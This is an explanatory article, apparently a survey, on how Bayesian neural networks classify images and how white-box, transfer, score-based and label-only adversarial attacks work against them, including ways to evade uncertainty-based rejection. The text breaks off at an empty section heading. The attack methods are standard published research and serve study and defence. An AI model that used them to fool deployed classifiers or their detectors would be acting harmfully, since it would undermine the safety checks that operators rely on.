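# Bayesian Neural Networks under White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers

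## What are a Bayesian neural network, an uncertainty estimate and an adversarial attack?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. A BNN averages the predictions of many networks drawn from that distribution, and the spread of those predictions gives an uncertainty estimate. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that causes a classifier to make an error, usually by predicting the wrong class. Such attacks work well on ordinary image classifiers, which tend to assign the wrong class a high probability, so the error can't be detected from the probability alone.

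Researchers have therefore asked whether attacks fool BNNs less often, and whether BNNs' uncertainty rises on attacked images, so that a system could refuse to act on them. The answers depend heavily on what the attacker can access. One attacker may have a full copy of the network and compute its gradients, which measure how much the output changes as each pixel changes. Another may only be able to send images to a web service and see the answers it returns. Most of the experiments use small standard image sets with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

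### From one set of weights to a distribution

An image classifier computes a probability for each class from an image's pixel values. Its last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The network's weights, often millions of numbers, determine the computation. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) describes a network with weights w as a distribution P(y | x, w) over the label y of an image x. Ordinary training looks for the single w that makes the training labels most probable, which gives a deterministic network.

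A high softmax probability from a network with a single set of weights is weak evidence that the answer is right. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) illustrated this in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* with a two-class problem whose training data fill a middle interval. Outside that interval, the fitted function keeps going in the same direction, and softmax turns the resulting large score into a probability of 1 at a point far from any example. Many other functions fit the training data about as well but behave quite differently outside the interval, and a single set of weights represents only one of them.

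A BNN keeps them. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weights before any data. Bayes' rule then reweights every setting by how well it accounts for the training data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

This is the posterior. To classify a new image, the network averages over it, which gives the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a neural network. In practice a program draws M sets of weights w₁, …, w_M from the posterior and averages their outputs:

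p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

Each draw, together with its prediction, is a Monte Carlo sample. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) used M = 100 samples in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) also used 100 for prediction in *Attacking Bayes*, but found 10 enough for each step of an attack. A deterministic network is the special case in which one w has all the probability, so every draw is the same.

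### Five ways to get a posterior

The exact posterior also cannot be computed in practice, so "BNN" in this literature nearly always means a network with an approximate posterior. Five approximation methods are common, and they differ enough that a result for one may not hold for another.

*Monte Carlo dropout* takes the least computation of these methods. Dropout sets a random subset of the network's units to zero at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani left it on at prediction time, so that each pass through the network zeroes a new random subset and counts as one draw. This requires no retraining if the network was trained with dropout. They showed that dropout training amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a related model, the deep Gaussian process. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes one drawback, which is that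 the dropout rate sets both how strongly training restrains the network and how large the uncertainty comes out.

*Bayes by Backprop*, the method of Blundell and colleagues, gives each weight its own bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. At each training step the program draws standard normal noise z, sets w = μ + σz, computes the loss, and adjusts μ and σ by gradient descent. The loss for the approximate posterior q has two parts:

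KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E_q[log p(D | w)]

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. The second rewards weights that fit the data. Minimising their sum also minimises the divergence between q and the true posterior, so the method works even though the true posterior is unknown. This approach is called variational inference. The version described here doubles the number of parameters. Papers also call it mean-field variational inference, because the weights vary independently of one another, and Feng and colleagues call it parameter-space variational inference.

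*Function-space variational inference* does the same kind of optimisation over the functions that the weights produce. Two very different sets of weights can compute the same function, so the distance between two weight distributions may have little to do with how much their predictions differ. Feng and colleagues treated it as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates among the approximate methods they tested.

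*Probabilistic backpropagation* also keeps a mean and a variance for each weight, but it processes the training examples one at a time. After each example, it multiplies the current bell curves by that example's likelihood and replaces them with the bell curves closest to the result. It passes means and variances forward through the layers, so a single pass yields a bell curve over the network's outputs. Rawat and colleagues sampled outputs from that curve instead of sampling weights.

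*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior and takes its stopping points as draws. If the simulation runs long enough, the draws come from the exact posterior, so researchers use HMC as the reference. It takes an enormous amount of computation because each small movement of the particle needs a gradient over the whole training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips. On CIFAR-10 they needed 70,248 such movements per draw, and the full run took as much computation as 60 million passes over the data in ordinary training. Faster variants have appeared since, but *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the method as confined to relatively small networks and datasets.

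Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC with several methods that need less computation, using CIFAR-10 test images. Mean-field variational inference chose the same top class as HMC on 88.75% of them. A separate HMC run agreed with the others on 94.01%, which is roughly the most agreement an approximation could be expected to reach. Mean-field inference was the worst match among the posterior approximations they tried, though they did not try dropout, function-space inference or probabilistic backpropagation. Gillis and Trappenberg give the usual explanation, which is that good settings of the weights lie in many separate regions, and both mean-field inference and dropout stay close to one of them. The draws are then too similar, so the network's uncertainty is too low.

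Variational inference, however, scales better than HMC-type Monte Carlo sampling. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that in small test networks it needed about a hundredth of the operations, and that the computation needed for sampling grew much faster with the number of weights. Sources disagree about whether Bayes by Backprop works for large networks. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, writes that large models trained this way fail to converge. Feng and colleagues call the method scalable, and used it to train an 18-layer network that reached almost 95% accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. Eighteen layers is small by present standards, so both may be right.

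A more faithful approximation of the posterior does not always make a network more robust. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted by ordinary damage such as noise and blur, Izmailov and colleagues found that their HMC network averaged 70.9% accuracy, against 75.4% for the mean-field network, which approximates the posterior more crudely.

### Three measures of uncertainty

All three measures start from the M draws. Two of them use entropy, which for a set of class probabilities is

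H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. For ten classes, the maximum is 2.303 nats, where a nat is the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm. Below, pₘ denotes the class probabilities from draw m, and p̄ denotes their average.

- Predictive entropy = H(p̄)
- Mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)
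- Variation ratio = 1 − f/M, where f is the number of draws that pick the most popular class

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that each draw has by itself, so what remains is disagreement among the draws. The variation ratio is a blunter measure of disagreement that looks only at each draw's top class. It runs from 0 to 1 − 1/K. (Rawat and colleagues print a different upper limit, which appears to be a slip.)

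A two-class example with two draws shows how the measures come apart.

| Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy of the draws | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average and therefore the same predictive entropy. In the top row, each draw gives one class a high probability, but the draws disagree on which class. This might happen when the training data are not enough to determine the answer. In the middle row, every draw gives the two classes equal probability, as might happen with a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Only mutual information distinguishes the two cases. The variation ratio is 0.5 in the top row, the maximum for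 two classes, and in the middle row it depends on how the program breaks ties.

Suppose the image in the bottom row belongs to the first class. The network is then wrong, but every uncertainty measure is still close to zero. None of the formulas includes the true label, so the measures are low whenever all of a BNN's draws make the same confident mistake. An attacker who wants to get past an uncertainty check looks for such an image.

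Many researchers call the mean entropy of the draws *data* or *aleatoric* uncertainty and the mutual information *model* or *epistemic* uncertainty, and hope that model uncertainty in particular will expose unfamiliar images. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that this split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either type depending on the kind of model. Valdenegro-Toro adds that an estimate of data uncertainty is not valid outside the region the training data cover, which may well be where attacked images lie. The split does not work for a deterministic network, because its mutual information and variation ratio are always zero, which leaves only entropy.

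### Attacked images and the budget

An adversarial image is x̃ = x + η, where x is a normal image and η is a change that the attacker chooses. To get a wrong label, the attacker looks for the η that makes the classifier's loss on the true label as large as possible while η stays within a perturbation budget ε:

maximise L(p̄(x + η), y) subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖η‖ determines what counts as a small perturbation. Under the L∞ norm, all pixels may change at once, each by at most ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. The same numerical limit allows very different perturbations under the two norms. On an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.3 allows an L2 change of up to 8.4, whereas an L2 change of 0.3 spread evenly moves each pixel by only about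 0.01.

Feng and colleagues used the standard L∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) bounds its attacks in L2 instead. Papers routinely describe adversarial changes as imperceptible, which is fair for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but on MNIST at 0.3 a person can easily see the change and still read the digit.

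### What the attacker knows and what the attacker wants

A *white-box* attacker knows the network and can compute its gradients. For a BNN, Feng and colleagues take this to mean that the attacker knows the whole model and its parameters and can sample from its posterior. The attacker still cannot know which samples the defender will draw for a given prediction, but with enough samples, the attacker's and defender's averages are nearly the same.

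A *black-box* attacker has no access to the target's gradients. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026), a paper on detecting attacks against the image-and-text model CLIP, distinguishes several ways to attack without them. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains a surrogate network, crafts images on it, and submits them to the target, hoping they fool both networks. In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the target and reads the class probabilities it returns. In a label-only attack, the target returns only its chosen class, so each query gives the attacker less information. Papers use *grey-box* inconsistently for cases between white-box and black-box. It may mean an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data but not the weights, or one who knows the classifier but not the detector attached to it.

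None of this settles what the attacker is trying to achieve. A white-box attacker may care only about the label. An attacker with no gradients at all may still try to control the uncertainty. Access and aim are separate properties, and together they give four cases:

| | Aims at a wrong label | Aims at the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gradients | Follows the gradient of the classification loss | Follows the gradient of the entropy, alone or after securing a wrong label |
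| Lacks the gradients | Crafts images on a surrogate, or queries until the label changes | Crafts images on a surrogate BNN, or queries while tracking the entropy |

The bottom-right case is practical when a service returns averaged class probabilities, because anyone can compute the predictive entropy from them. Mutual information is harder to obtain because it depends on the individual draws.

An attack on the uncertainty estimate can either lower or raise it. Lowering it helps a misclassified image pass a check that rejects uncertain inputs. Raising it on normal images makes the system reject inputs it would have handled correctly, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) studies attacks in both directions. An adaptive attack is one designed against the whole defence, including any rule that rejects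 uncertain images.

An attack described as "white-box" therefore may or may not target the uncertainty estimate. In Wan and Yang's threat model, for example, the attacker has full access to the classifier but optimises only for a wrong label. The detector then scores the finished images, so the test measures how well it performs against an attacker who does not try to avoid it.

### Rejecting uncertain images

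The detector rejects an image x when u(x) > τ, where u is an uncertainty measure and τ is a threshold. The hard part is choosing τ, because a lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more normal images.

The share of normal images that the rule rejects is its *false-positive rate*. A defender can set it in advance by scoring a batch of normal images and choosing τ so that, say, 95% of them score below it, which gives a rate of 5%. But if one image in a thousand is attacked and the detector catches 99% of those, then out of 100,000 images it flags 99 attacked ones and 4,995 normal ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false. This is why Wan and Yang work at far lower rates, with 27 false alarms in 100,000 normal images. Their detection rate counts only attacked images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, so failed attacks don't affect it.

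*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids picking a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the measure is no better than chance. Below 0.5, attacked images tend to have lower uncertainty than normal ones. However, AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Wan and Yang point out that detection at a very low false-positive rate depends on the few normal images with the highest uncertainty, so good overall separation does not guarantee good detection at that rate.

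*Selective accuracy* is the share of images the network classifies correctly after the most uncertain ones are rejected. If uncertainty is informative, it should rise with the rejection rate. Feng and colleagues average it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%, using a test set that is half normal and half attacked images. For a classifier that gets every normal image right and every attacked one wrong, they give 87.5% as the best possible average and 12.5% as the worst. Those figures assume that accuracy changes linearly with the rejection rate, but it follows a curve because the pool of accepted images shrinks. If a share r of the images is rejected and all of them are normal, accuracy on the rest is (0.5 − r)/(1 − r). Averaging over the curve gives a worst possible average of about 15.3% and a best of about 84.7%.

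### Why anyone expected attacked images to look uncertain

Attacked images may be detectable because they differ from the training data. Natural images of digits fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel patterns, and the training set samples that part but contains nothing like an attacker's pattern of tiny changes. According to Feng and colleagues, early work started from the intuition that adversarial images lie off this region, the "data manifold". Rawat and colleagues added the Bayesian part of the argument. Probabilistic models such as Gaussian processes are confident near their training data and less confident farther away. A BNN should behave the same way, because the data constrain its draws near the training examples but leave them free to differ elsewhere. The draws should therefore disagree about an image outside the region, and mutual information measures that disagreement.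 On this view, a BNN might still misclassify the image, but its uncertainty estimate would be high.

Every step in that chain can fail. The attacked image stays within ε of a normal one, which may be too close for the draws to disagree. The draws come from an approximate posterior, and if they are all near one solution, they can agree even on images far from the data. Uncertainty estimates can also fail on images that nobody has tampered with. Izmailov and colleagues trained their HMC network on CIFAR-10 and used its confidence in the predicted class to detect photographs of street-number digits, which look nothing like the training classes. The AUROC was 0.88, against 0.99 for a method designed for that task. Valdenegro-Toro shows that a dropout network trained on digits assigns very low entropy to some pictures of clothing.

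The most serious gap in the argument is that it describes how uncertainty behaves on typical images away from the training data, but an attacker can choose an atypical one. The perturbation budget allows a vast number of candidate images, and the attacker needs only one that the network misclassifies with low uncertainty.

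## How does each attacker attack a network whose weights are random?

When a BNN draws new weights for each prediction, its predictions and gradients vary between queries. Only the average prediction over the posterior stays fixed, and an attack on the predicted label has to push that average towards a wrong class. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of a good estimate of the average. A black-box attacker has to use a gradient from another network, estimate one from the target's outputs, or search for an adversarial image without a gradient.

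### FGSM and PGD

The two standard white-box attacks both start from a linear approximation. For a small change η, the loss rises by about η · ∇ₓL, which multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's gradient and adds up the results. If each pixel may move by at most ε, the sum is largest when every pixel moves the full ε in the direction of its own gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes exactly that move:

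x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(p̄(x), y))

The attacker then clips any pixel values outside the valid range. FGSM needs only one gradient, but the linear approximation gets worse as ε grows, because the gradient may change a lot between the start and end of the step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient along the way. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(p̄(xₜ), y)))

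where α is a step smaller than ε, and Π returns any pixel that has strayed too far to the edge of its allowed range. Feng and colleagues give 10, 20 and 40 steps as the standard choices. Papers call the version without a random start iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. Under an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and Π shrinks the whole change to length ε.

These formulas also work for a BNN, but p̄ is then an average over M draws of the weights, so each gradient takes M backward passes. A 40-step attack with 100 draws per step needs 4,000 passes, compared with 40 for an ordinary network.

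### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

An attacker can combine the draws' gradients in two ways, and they generally point in different directions. Let qₘ be the probability that draw m gives to the true class. The draw's own cross-entropy loss is Lₘ = −ln qₘ, and the loss of the averaged prediction is

L = −ln((1/M) Σₘ qₘ)

Differentiating with respect to the image gives

∇L = −Σₘ ∇qₘ / Σₘ qₘ

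Since ∇Lₘ = −∇qₘ/qₘ, each term −∇qₘ equals qₘ∇Lₘ. Substituting this in gives

∇L = Σₘ wₘ∇Lₘ, where wₘ = qₘ / Σⱼ qⱼ

Rawat and colleagues derived this formula and used it to run FGSM on BNNs. It weights each draw's gradient by that draw's share of the total probability for the true class, so a draw that gives the true class almost no probability has almost no influence. The alternative is the plain average (1/M) Σₘ ∇Lₘ, which weights every draw equally and is the gradient of the average loss.

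A two-class example with two draws shows the difference. Suppose the draws give the true class 0.9 and 0.1. Each probability comes from a logit, which is the raw score before the softmax, and the two logits have input gradients a₁ and a₂. When a logit changes, the probability changes at the rate q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for both draws. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the attack on the loss of the average lowers the logits along

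0.09·a₁ + 0.09·a₂

A draw's own loss changes at the rate 1 − q, which is 0.1 for the first draw and 0.9 for the other. Averaging the two gradients therefore gives an attack along

0.05·a₁ + 0.45·a₂

This attack puts nine times as much weight on a₂ as on a₁. But draw 2 already picks the wrong class, and draw 1 keeps the average from doing the same.

An attacker that maximises the average loss can choose a failed attack over a successful one. Suppose two draws of the weights give the true class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02 on one candidate image, and 0.4 and 0.4 on another. The average loss is 1.96 on the first image and 0.92 on the second, so the attacker keeps the first. But the network's averaged probability for the true class is 0.505 on the first image, which it still classifies correctly, and 0.4 on the second, which it misclassifies. An attacker that maximises the loss of the averaged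 probability would choose the second image, because that loss is 0.68 on the first and 0.92 on the second.

Feng and colleagues describe averaging the gradients as the weaker attack for convex losses such as cross-entropy. The gap may be small in practice. Rawat and colleagues found that the networks' uncertainty behaved similarly under both versions, although they took a single FGSM step and tested only on MNIST. The two directions coincide when all draws give the true class the same probability. Däubener and Fischer (2022) point out in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that the directions also coincide for a loss that is linear in the network's outputs, such as the margin between the true class and one fixed rival.

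### The attacker's draws and the defender's draws

Even a white-box attacker computes the perturbation on one set of draws, and the network then classifies the image with another. Däubener and Fischer worked out what this mismatch is worth to the defender. They took a classifier whose scores are linear in the image and asked when its prediction survives a perturbation δ that the attacker computed on different draws. The prediction survives if, for every rival class,

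margin / (‖g‖ · cos α) > ‖δ‖

Here the margin is the true class's lead over the rival under the defender's weight draws, g is the gradient of that lead, and α is the angle between δ and the direction that reduces the lead fastest. If α is 90° or more, the perturbation cannot make the network predict the rival. An attacker who knows a deterministic linear network can make cos α equal to 1. Random weights make cos α smaller, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation to reach the boundary.

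The attacker can reduce the mismatch by averaging over more draws. Däubener and Fischer tested this on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with several kinds of random network, including a variational BNN and two dropout networks. Accuracy under attack fell in all of them as the number of attack draws rose from 1 to 100 or more. Evaluating a BNN with a single-step attack that uses one draw will therefore make it look more robust than it is. This affects PGD less, because PGD takes fresh draws at every step and their errors partly cancel over the run.

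Using more draws for prediction made almost no difference to the defender's accuracy under attack. Against an attack that used 100 draws, the FashionMNIST BNN kept 35.8% accuracy when it predicted with one draw and 36.5% when it predicted with 100. The accuracy of the two dropout networks changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Averaging more draws brings the defender's gradient closer to the attacker's, but it also removes noise that had made the gradient estimate longer. The condition depends on the product ‖g‖ · cos α, whose expected value is the same for any number of prediction draws.

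### Borrowing a gradient: transfer attacks

A transfer attacker runs FGSM or PGD on a surrogate, which may be a network trained on the same public dataset or one already published for the same task. The attacker can also label images with the target's outputs and train a surrogate on them. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, adapted this last approach to BNNs by replacing each training image's label with the BNN's averaged class probabilities and training an ordinary network on the result. This takes one query per training image, and the attack itself needs none. Random weights give little protection here because each noisy output is only one of thousands of labels.

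Adversarial images made on surrogate networks can also fool the target because networks trained for the same task learn partly the same class boundaries. In a simplified picture, each network's gradient is the sum of a part shared by all the networks and an individual part specific to that network. Suppose the individual part is three times as long as the shared part and points in an unrelated direction for every network. The gradient of one surrogate has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's gradient. Averaging the gradients of 100 surrogates cancels most of their individual parts and raises the cosine to 0.30. More surrogates could not raise it above 0.32, because the target's individual part remains.

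Training many separate surrogates takes a lot of computation, and sampling from a posterior gives similar variety with less. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, give another reason to use posterior samples. The target's final weights depend on a random starting point and the random order of the training images, so an attacker who knows the data and architecture but not the weights can treat the target as roughly one draw from the posterior. The best image to submit is then the one that minimizes the true class's average probability over that posterior.

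Gubri and colleagues drew the samples with a training method called cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD). Each cycle raises the learning rate to move the weights to a new region, lowers it to let them settle, then adds noise and saves several sets of weights. A single training run produced 30 sets on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack uses one set per step, in turn, so it takes no more computation than attacking a single network. It therefore follows the average of the gradients, although their theory is based on the gradient of the average.

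The table gives their success rates for I-FGSM at an L∞ budget of 4/255 when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 epochs | ImageNet success | ImageNet epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 77.6% | 300 | 57.8% | 130 |
| cSGLD samples | 92.7% | 300 | 90.8% | 225 |
| Five ordinary networks | 94.8% | 1,500 | 92.8% | 650 |
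| Fifteen ordinary networks | 97.8% | 4,500 | 98.3% | 1,950 |

The posterior samples did nearly as well as five separately trained networks, with a fifth to a third of the training. These gains are far smaller than the largest improvement reported in the paper's abstract, 83.2 percentage points. That figure comes from one pair of small MNIST networks under an L2 budget, where the cSGLD surrogate succeeded on 98.6% of images and the ordinary surrogate on 15.4%. The ordinary surrogate did so poorly because gradients had shrunk to practically zero on about 91% of images for networks of its type, and an L2 attack has to divide by the gradient's length. Under an L∞ budget, the gain for the same pair of networks was 19.9 points.

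Another of their MNIST results supports this explanation. When surrogate and target shared an architecture, attacks from one ordinary surrogate succeeded on 17.2% of images with plain L2 I-FGSM, but on 80.7% with a version that adds momentum and rescales each gradient. This change reduced cSGLD's advantage from about 80 points to 17, so most of the headline gain probably arose because plain I-FGSM worked poorly with the ordinary surrogate.

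Sampling the posterior more faithfully with HMC did not produce a better surrogate either. Gubri and colleagues tested this on a small MNIST network. Under the L∞ budget, images crafted on the HMC samples fooled a target of the same architecture only 1.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for images from one ordinary network and 61.8% for images from cSGLD. Here too, the gradients had vanished on most images (about 86%).

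Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, built their posterior around a network that somebody had already trained. They treated its weights as the centre of a bell curve and sampled around them. They also fine-tuned the network so that it stays accurate when its weights shift in the most damaging direction, and estimated the spread of each weight from the path that training took, a method known as SWAG. On CIFAR-10, they measured how much each addition contributed to I-FGSM's average success against six other architectures:

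| Surrogate | Average success |
|---|---|
| One fixed network | 43.1% |
| Random noise around its weights | 57.4% |
| Noise and fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| Noise, fine-tuning and SWAG | 83.4% |

Using noise of the same size on every weight gives a very crude posterior, but it added 14 points without retraining. Estimating the spread from data added only about 4 points. Together with the HMC result, this suggests that varied draws with usable gradients matter more for a surrogate than an accurate posterior does.

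On ImageNet, at a budget of 8/255, Li and colleagues' full method averaged a 91.3% success rate against ten target architectures. The next best method averaged 72.3%, and the paper reports this advantage of about 19 points. That method also attacks many sets of weights collected during fine-tuning, so the 19-point gap is between two ways of getting varied weights. Both methods did much better than plain I-FGSM, which attacks a single fixed network and averaged 27.7%.

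Neither paper attacked a Bayesian target, so neither shows how well a Bayesian surrogate works against one. Gubri and colleagues attacked only deterministic networks. Li and colleagues attacked ordinary networks, networks hardened by training on attacked images, and networks that average predictions over noisy copies of the image. A Bayesian surrogate may work well against a Bayesian target, because a BNN that averages its draws cancels some of its peculiarities. In the simplified picture above, a target that averaged 100 unrelated networks would raise the cosine from 0.30 to 0.92. Real posterior draws are much more alike, so the attacker would benefit less.

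### Rebuilding a gradient from scores

An attacker who can read the target's class probabilities can estimate its gradient by finite differences. The attacker moves the image a small distance h in some direction u, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the answers:

(f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)) / 2h

Here f is the score the service returns for the true class. If u changes one pixel at a time, estimating the full gradient for an MNIST-sized image of 784 pixels takes 1,568 queries. Yuan and colleagues attacked BNNs this way, querying the averaged prediction and passing the estimated gradient to FGSM or PGD.

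Random weights add noise to every answer. Suppose the score from one draw has standard deviation s, and each query averages M fresh draws. Each answer then has standard deviation s/√M. The difference between two independent answers has standard deviation s√2/√M, and dividing by 2h gives

noise = s / (h√(2M))

The small step h in the denominator amplifies the noise. With h = 0.01, the formula gives:

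| Spread of one draw's score, s | M = 1 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

The lower row is closer to Däubener and Fischer's measurements. Single-draw predictions of the correct class's probability had an average spread of 0.019 in their FashionMNIST BNN and between 0.015 and 0.020 in their dropout networks. These are averages over normal test images, many of them easy to classify, so the spread may well be larger near a class boundary.

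Whether this noise matters depends on the size of the gradient. In the same FashionMNIST BNN, the average gradient had a length of about 0.52, or roughly 0.019 per pixel. With s = 0.019 and M = 100, the noise in a one-pixel difference is 0.13, seven times the signal. Noise falls only with the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes 50 times as many draws. An attacker who estimates the gradient one pixel at a time would therefore need about 78,400 queries for one rough gradient, and about three million for a 40-step PGD attack.

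Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) needs far fewer queries. It moves every pixel at once, each by +h or −h at random, and multiplies the measured difference by the pattern of signs to estimate the gradient. The noise in each difference is still 0.13, but the signal is typically as large as the whole gradient, 0.52. Each measurement mixes the effects of all 784 pixels, so the attacker has to average over many random patterns. With 784 patterns, which take 1,568 queries, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.7 with the true gradient. The one-pixel method needs 78,400 queries to do as well. However, SPSA moves the image 28 times as far in L2 distance, so its estimate is less accurate where the score curves.

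A larger h also reduces the noise but makes the difference less accurate. *Output Randomization* (2021) tested this trade-off on MNIST with ZOO, a finite-difference attack, against a network that added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (variance 0.01) to its outputs, as in the upper row of the table. A larger h raised the attack's success against the noisy network only slightly and sharply reduced its success against the undefended one.

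Several defences add noise for this reason. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) adds it to each incoming image to disturb the attacker's estimates. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) argues that such noise prevents finite differences from converging to the true gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) calculates that noise could raise the number of queries to 10¹⁵ or more. These arguments apply less well to a BNN that averages many draws, because its noise is small and repeated queries average out to the gradient of p̄, which is what the attacker wants.

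The noise also requires the service to draw new weights for every query. If it draws M sets of weights once and reuses them, the same image always gets the same answer, and the attacker faces an ordinary fixed ensemble. An HMC network usually works this way, since it stores a finite list of draws.

### Searching without a gradient

Other score-based attacks do not estimate a gradient. Square Attack changes a random square patch of the image by as much as the budget allows, queries the target, and keeps the change if the loss rises. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the label-only methods, but it needs the target's scores.

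Random search copes better with random weights because it doesn't divide the noise by a small h. If the standard deviation s of a single draw is 0.02 and the service averages 100 draws, each answer has a standard deviation of 0.002, so a patch that lowers the true class's probability by 0.01 stands out. With one draw per answer, the noise is twice as large as the improvement. The attacker can also get stuck if it keeps comparing new candidates with a score that was low by chance, because images that are actually better then fail to beat it. Querying the current image again alongside each new candidate prevents this but doubles the number of queries.

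Yuan and colleagues' genetic algorithm works with a whole population of candidates:

1. Draw k random perturbations within the budget and add each one to the image.
2. Query the BNN on every candidate and score each by its loss.
3. Pick random pairs and keep the higher-scoring member of each.
4. Combine the winners to make new candidates, and randomly alter some of them.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of generations and return the best perturbation.

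A poor candidate can survive one round by chance, but the next round tests its descendants on newly sampled weights. The algorithm can also make progress where the gradient is close to zero, and it fooled some BNNs more often than PGD did.

### Attacks that see only the label

If the service returns only its chosen class, the attacker can still estimate the direction of the gradient at the class boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and uses a binary search along the line to the original image to find a point close to the boundary. The attacker then tries many small random perturbations at that point and checks which ones restore the true label. Adding up the other perturbations and subtracting those that restored the true label estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker takes a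 step in that direction and searches again, and repeating this moves the misclassified image closer to the original.

Random answers easily break this procedure. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) randomly flipped a small share of an MNIST classifier's answers and measured the attack's final perturbation as a root-mean-square change per pixel. A smaller perturbation is better for the attacker.

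| Share of answers flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

HopSkipJump's binary search is a weak point, because one wrong answer can send it far from the boundary. PopSkipJump replaces it with a statistical search. It models the probability of the true label along the line as an S-shaped curve, chooses each query to reveal as much as possible about that curve, and estimates the noise level as it goes. It then calculates how many perturbations it needs to estimate the direction as well as HopSkipJump would without noise. If every answer is wrong with probability ε, PopSkipJump's formula multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is only 1.23 for 5% errors and 1.56 for 10%.

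Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also attacked networks that keep dropout on at prediction time, so each answer comes from a single random draw of the network. Per iteration, PopSkipJump did about as well against these networks as HopSkipJump did against the same networks without dropout, but it needed more queries, up to a million per image at the highest noise levels tested. They concluded that this kind of randomness gives almost no extra protection against label-only attacks. HopSkipJump also works if it takes a majority vote over repeated queries, but it then needed far more queries than PopSkipJump, partly because it places its test points so close to the boundary that the answers are nearly random, while PopSkipJump spreads them more widely.

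A BNN that averages 100 draws before choosing a label is easier to attack than those dropout networks. Its label changes between queries only where the averaged probabilities of the top two classes are nearly tied, and an attacker can place most test points outside that narrow region.

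## What did the first side-by-side comparison find?

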